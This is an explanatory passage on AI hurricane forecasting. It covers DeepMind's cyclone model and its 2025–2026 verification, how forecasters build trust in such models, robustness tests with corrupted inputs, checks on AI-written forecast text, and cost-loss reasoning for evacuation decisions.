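Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the cyclone model, which the company published in *Nature* in August. The model is a version of FGN, the ensemble model whose cyclone winds were too weak in the 178-storm benchmark. Its developers trained it on global weather data and an archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. The archive includes each storm's maximum wind, which compensates for the cyclones in ERA5 being too weak. In a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model had an advantage of more than a day over other leading models, with its three-day forecasts about as accurate as their two-day forecasts.

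The center then scored the model on the live 2025 season. The table converts figures from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which compares average errors on the same set of forecasts. It measures those errors against the "best track", the center's own reconstruction of each storm afterward.

| Forecast | Official | DeepMind | ECMWF, physics-based | Forecasts compared |
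|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 190 km | 103 |
| Atlantic position, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 323 km | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 131 km | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 252 km | 49 |
| Atlantic wind, 3 days | 27 km/h | 27 km/h | 55 km/h | 104 |
| Atlantic wind, 5 days | 38 km/h | 41 km/h | 65 km/h | 59 |
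| Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days | 19 km/h | 24 km/h | 38 km/h | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days | 26 km/h | 31 km/h | 48 km/h | 49 |

Storm-track results mostly confirmed the extra day of lead time. In the Atlantic, the three-day error of DeepMind's model was almost the same as the two-day error of ECMWF's physics-based model (121 km), although the advantage was gone by day five. Compared with the official forecast, DeepMind's model gained only about nine hours of lead time at three days.

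The results for wind are less impressive. In the center's final figures, DeepMind beat the official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic at three of eight lead times, although Local 10 had reported that it did so at most of them. In the eastern Pacific, it was behind at all eight. It was still far better than the global physics-based models, and in the Atlantic it generally beat the specialised hurricane models up to four days ahead.

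The official forecast isn't independent of DeepMind's model, because the specialists could see the model's output while they wrote it. When the model's track forecasts were more accurate than theirs, they had evidently given it less weight than they should have in hindsight, though that was reasonable in its first season.

### What only a live season can test

A retrospective test can quickly cover every storm from several years, but it usually assumes that each forecast was ready when someone needed it. The National Hurricane Center's forecast from noon observations goes out at 3 p.m., about an hour before the GFS run from the same observations finishes. Forecasters therefore shift the previous run to match the storm's observed position, and the center scores such models in this adjusted form. A model is less useful if its output arrives late or not at all. Cangialosi and colleagues report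 that some AI models were not consistently available on time in 2025. DeepMind's was missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

Live use also exposes forecasts that jump around from run to run. A model that puts a storm 50 km too far left in one run and 50 km too far right in the next has the same average error as one that is always 50 km too far right, but it is much harder to use, because a city can't order an evacuation at noon and cancel it at six. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts swung back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right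 track sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

Live verification is limited by its small sample. In October 2025, GFS wrongly forecast that Hurricane Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica, and that one storm raised the model's Atlantic track errors for the season by roughly 20–30% at lead times of four to seven days. In 2026 the Atlantic had only one hurricane, Isaias, although the eastern Pacific had ten (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also share many of their errors, so 59 five-day forecasts amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests.

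A second season of results helps forecasters judge whether to rely on a model. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific beat the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, and matched them closely on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a consensus aid that weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases. In October, DeepMind's model indicated a week in advance that Isaias could form. Brown says the AI models forecast its track quite well, though Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, cautions against treating DeepMind's success as a success for AI models in general.

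### What earns a forecaster's trust

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning about AI models and building trust in them. The National Hurricane Center tested the models with partners before using them for any operational decision, then let forecasters gain experience with them over a season. Hogsett wants forecasters to see how a model behaves in many situations and is reluctant to judge one by a single storm. The AI models picked up Hurricane Melissa's likely track and strength very early, but he notes that the traditional models did better in other cases.

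Forecasters can work around a model's weakness more easily if they know about it. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast hurricane tracks better than its physics-based counterpart but predicted intensity no better than a simple statistical baseline. A specialist who knows this can use the model for the track and ignore its winds. The weakness seems to come partly from training. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that a model trained like the operational version, with extra fine-tuning on rollouts, had accurate tracks but storms that were far too weak. Fine-tuning without rollouts kept most of the track accuracy, and the model then matched the physics-based one on intensity, or beat it beyond 36 hours. This fits the averaging described earlier, since a longer rollout has more uncertainty to smooth over.

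ECMWF has since developed a correction, which *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents as a response to this persistent weakness. Local 10 reports that it cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

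In 2025 the DeepMind model's ensemble was the best at predicting rapid intensification (a rise in wind speed of at least 55 km/h in 24 hours) two to three days ahead, but it struggled at shorter lead times. Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so the specialist has to judge which one suits a given storm.

So far, explanations of how a model works have mattered less than its record. Hogsett says forecasters need to understand why a model gave its answer, and expects researchers to be able to explain this more fully in a few years. Google DeepMind calls it an open question how its model predicts intensity so well on a coarse 28 km grid. The center added the model to its consensus aids anyway, so a good record was enough for it to start using the model.

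Access to the model itself also matters, because a forecaster who receives only a finished map cannot rerun old storms, test how the model responds to faulty data, or keep using the model if its developer stops supporting it. Agencies can now do all three with the cyclone model, whose code and parameters Google DeepMind released in August 2026.

Most of this testimony comes from people who helped develop the model. Hogsett, Franklin and two of the people who wrote the center's verification report co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The center's scoring rules are long established, which limits the room for favouritism. But an agency that played no part in the work might ask for more before trusting the model, and its forecasters' views would be better evidence of what earns trust in general.

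### Two models, one starting point

Hogsett values AI models partly because their errors differ from those of physics-based models. A short calculation shows what that is worth. If two forecasts have the same typical error $\sigma$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, their average has a typical error of

$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two forecasts each have an error of 100 km, averaging them reduces the error to 71 km when their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 95 km when the correlation is 0.8.

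DeepMind's cyclone model and ECMWF's physics-based model both start from ECMWF's analysis, so if the analysis misplaces the high-pressure area that steers a hurricane, both forecasts will probably go wrong in the same direction. Two AI models that share this analysis and their training data are likely to have even more errors in common, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks on a map.

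The analysis is also how fresh observations reach the model. Brown points out that a specialist studies live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the center's track errors were smaller when US coastal watches or warnings were in force, and they credit the extra observations, including those from aircraft flown into the storm. The AI model benefits from such flights only if their data get into the analysis.

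An agency relying on the 0.3% figure would therefore save less than it expects, because someone still has to run a physics-based system to produce the analysis. Experimental systems that don't need a physics-based system would need their own seasons of live testing before agencies could rely on them.

### When the input is wrong

Observations contain errors, and some of those errors survive into the analysis. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested how much error a later version of FourCastNet could tolerate. They took the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018, when Florence was approaching the US coast, and added random noise to all 73 variables at every grid point:

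$$\tilde{x} = x + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\pm\alpha\mu,\;(\beta\sigma)^2\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the variable's mean and standard deviation, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ shifts all of it in one direction. They ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each noise level.

With no shift, the predicted track stayed accurate for noise of up to 10% of the standard deviation. It got worse from 20%, though the storm still generally moved in the right direction at 50%. The forecasts underestimated Florence's strength at every noise level, including zero. With any shift, the forecasts stopped making sense within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suspect that the model's fixed rescaling of its inputs causes this, because shifted values no longer centre on zero.

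Neither result is strong evidence about ordinary faults. Noise that is independent from one grid point to the next is easy to smooth away, whereas a badly calibrated satellite instrument would shift values across a whole region in the same direction. The shifts in the study resemble that kind of fault, but they were very large. Even the smallest changed values everywhere on Earth by 2% of the mean, which is about 20 hPa for sea-level pressure and almost 6°C for near-surface temperature. A shift of half a degree over one ocean would be a more useful test. The study also covers only one storm and one model.

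The most worrying result came from a second experiment, which started the model from random numbers. Within 84 hours, the model turned them into smooth, coherent pressure maps. A forecaster who saw only the later maps might not realise that the input was meaningless. Two variables still showed signs of the problem, as surface pressure stayed noisy and relative humidity kept impossible negative values. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest forcing such variables to stay within physical limits. That would remove the impossible values, but it could also remove one of the few visible signs of a bad input, so an agency would do better to check the data before the model runs.

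Somebody could also alter observations on purpose. Tests with random noise can't rule out harm from this, because deliberate errors needn't be random. When Hakim and Agrawal studied Hurricane Fiona, none of their 1,000 random changes had anything like the effect of the one they had searched for. The general defences are the ones agencies already use against honest mistakes: comparing each observation with its neighbours and with a recent forecast, tracking where data came from, and having a person investigate sudden disagreements between models.

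### Putting the forecast into words

Most people read or hear a description of a model's output and never see the output itself. A language model can now write that description. This is where hallucination could reach the public most directly, because the text can be fluent and still describe weather that isn't in the forecast.

The UVA Environmental Institute's *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) reports a test led by Timothy Higgins at the University of Virginia. His team compiled more than 1.3 million examples pairing forecast data with discussions written by National Weather Service meteorologists, and asked AI models to write such discussions from images of the forecasts. Over the whole forecast area, no model consistently beat a simple method based on the usual climate. The models were better at identifying whether a system was high or low pressure than at locating it.

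The usual scores for generated text compare its words with those of a human-written version. In one case, a model described a trough of low pressure over the southeastern US when the forecast showed a ridge of high pressure. A sentence such as "A trough will persist over the Southeast through Friday" would differ from the correct one by only one word in nine, so a word-matching score would rate it highly. The standard scores didn't clearly mark the model's text as worse. The researchers' own score, SPACE, checks whether the text names the right features in the right places, and it gave the model's description of the pressure system a zero.

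Newer language models may well do better on this test, but an agency that wants to use one still needs a check like this, because readers can't detect the mistake from the prose. The check is easier than verifying a weather forecast because the text only has to match the forecast it describes. The agency already has that forecast, so it can catch errors before publication.

### A missed warning or a false alarm

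Suppose a coastal hospital can move its patients inland for \$1 million, and that doing so would avoid a loss of \$20 million if hurricane winds arrive. Call the cost $C$, the avoidable loss $L$ and the probability of the winds $p$. The rule from the island example applies here too. Moving always costs $C$, while staying costs $pL$ on average, so the hospital should move when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

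An evacuation that costs \$1 million and prevents a \$20 million loss is worthwhile once the probability of that loss passes 5%. Most evacuations at this threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, but the policy still saves money on average because a false alarm wastes \$1 million, while a miss costs \$19 million more than evacuating would have. A boatyard that spends \$1 million to save \$3 million should wait until the probability passes 33%, so a single yes-or-no forecast can't serve both users.

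The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, because a hospital that follows it correctly can still lose money on a bad forecast. Suppose an overconfident ensemble gives a 2% chance of damaging winds in situations where they arrive 10% of the time. The hospital stays put, and over 100 such storms it loses \$200 million, when moving every time would have cost \$100 million. If the ensemble instead gives 8% when the real figure is 2%, the hospital spends \$100 million on moves to avoid \$40 million in losses.

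Human forecasters have calibration problems too. The center's outlooks give the chance that a storm will form within seven days. In the Atlantic in 2025, when the outlooks gave a 10–30% chance, storms formed more often than forecast. Errors at low probabilities matter most to users like the hospital, who have a lot to lose and should act early. A steady bias is fairly easy to correct once measured, but measuring it for rare events takes many seasons.

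The size of an ensemble matters for the same reason. If the true chance of the winds is 10% and an ideal ensemble has 50 independent members, there is an 11% chance that two or fewer will predict them. The hospital would then put the chance at 4% or less and stay. With 1,000 members, the number DeepMind now offers for each cyclone, a mistake that large would almost never happen. Google and NOAA are trying out these larger ensembles in forecasts of wind probabilities, but adding members won't help if they all share the same bias.

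Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a calibrated forecast may not distinguish dangerous storms from safer ones. If the winds strike in 4% of approaching storms, a forecaster who always says 4% is perfectly calibrated, but the hospital never moves and loses an average of \$800,000 per storm. A better forecaster might give 1% for four storms in five and 16% for the fifth, which still averages 4%. The hospital then moves only for the storms given 16%, and its average cost falls to \$360,000. The center's forecast cone similarly doesn't distinguish storms that are easy to forecast from those that are hard. Its width is based on the past five years of official forecast errors, and in 2026 it extends 176 km to each side of every Atlantic storm's predicted position at three days. A calibrated ensemble could give a narrower range for the easy storms and a wider one for the rest.

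The rule also shows why an agency shouldn't choose a model by a standard score alone. For rapid intensification, the center uses the critical success index,

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

which counts a miss and a false alarm equally. For the hospital, a miss is 19 times as bad, so it might be better off with a model that has a lower score and more false alarms.

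It should not go too far in that direction, because the simple rule treats every storm as a separate decision. If staff and patients' families stop taking warnings seriously after three unnecessary moves, a false alarm costs more than \$1 million, and the threshold should be higher than 5%.
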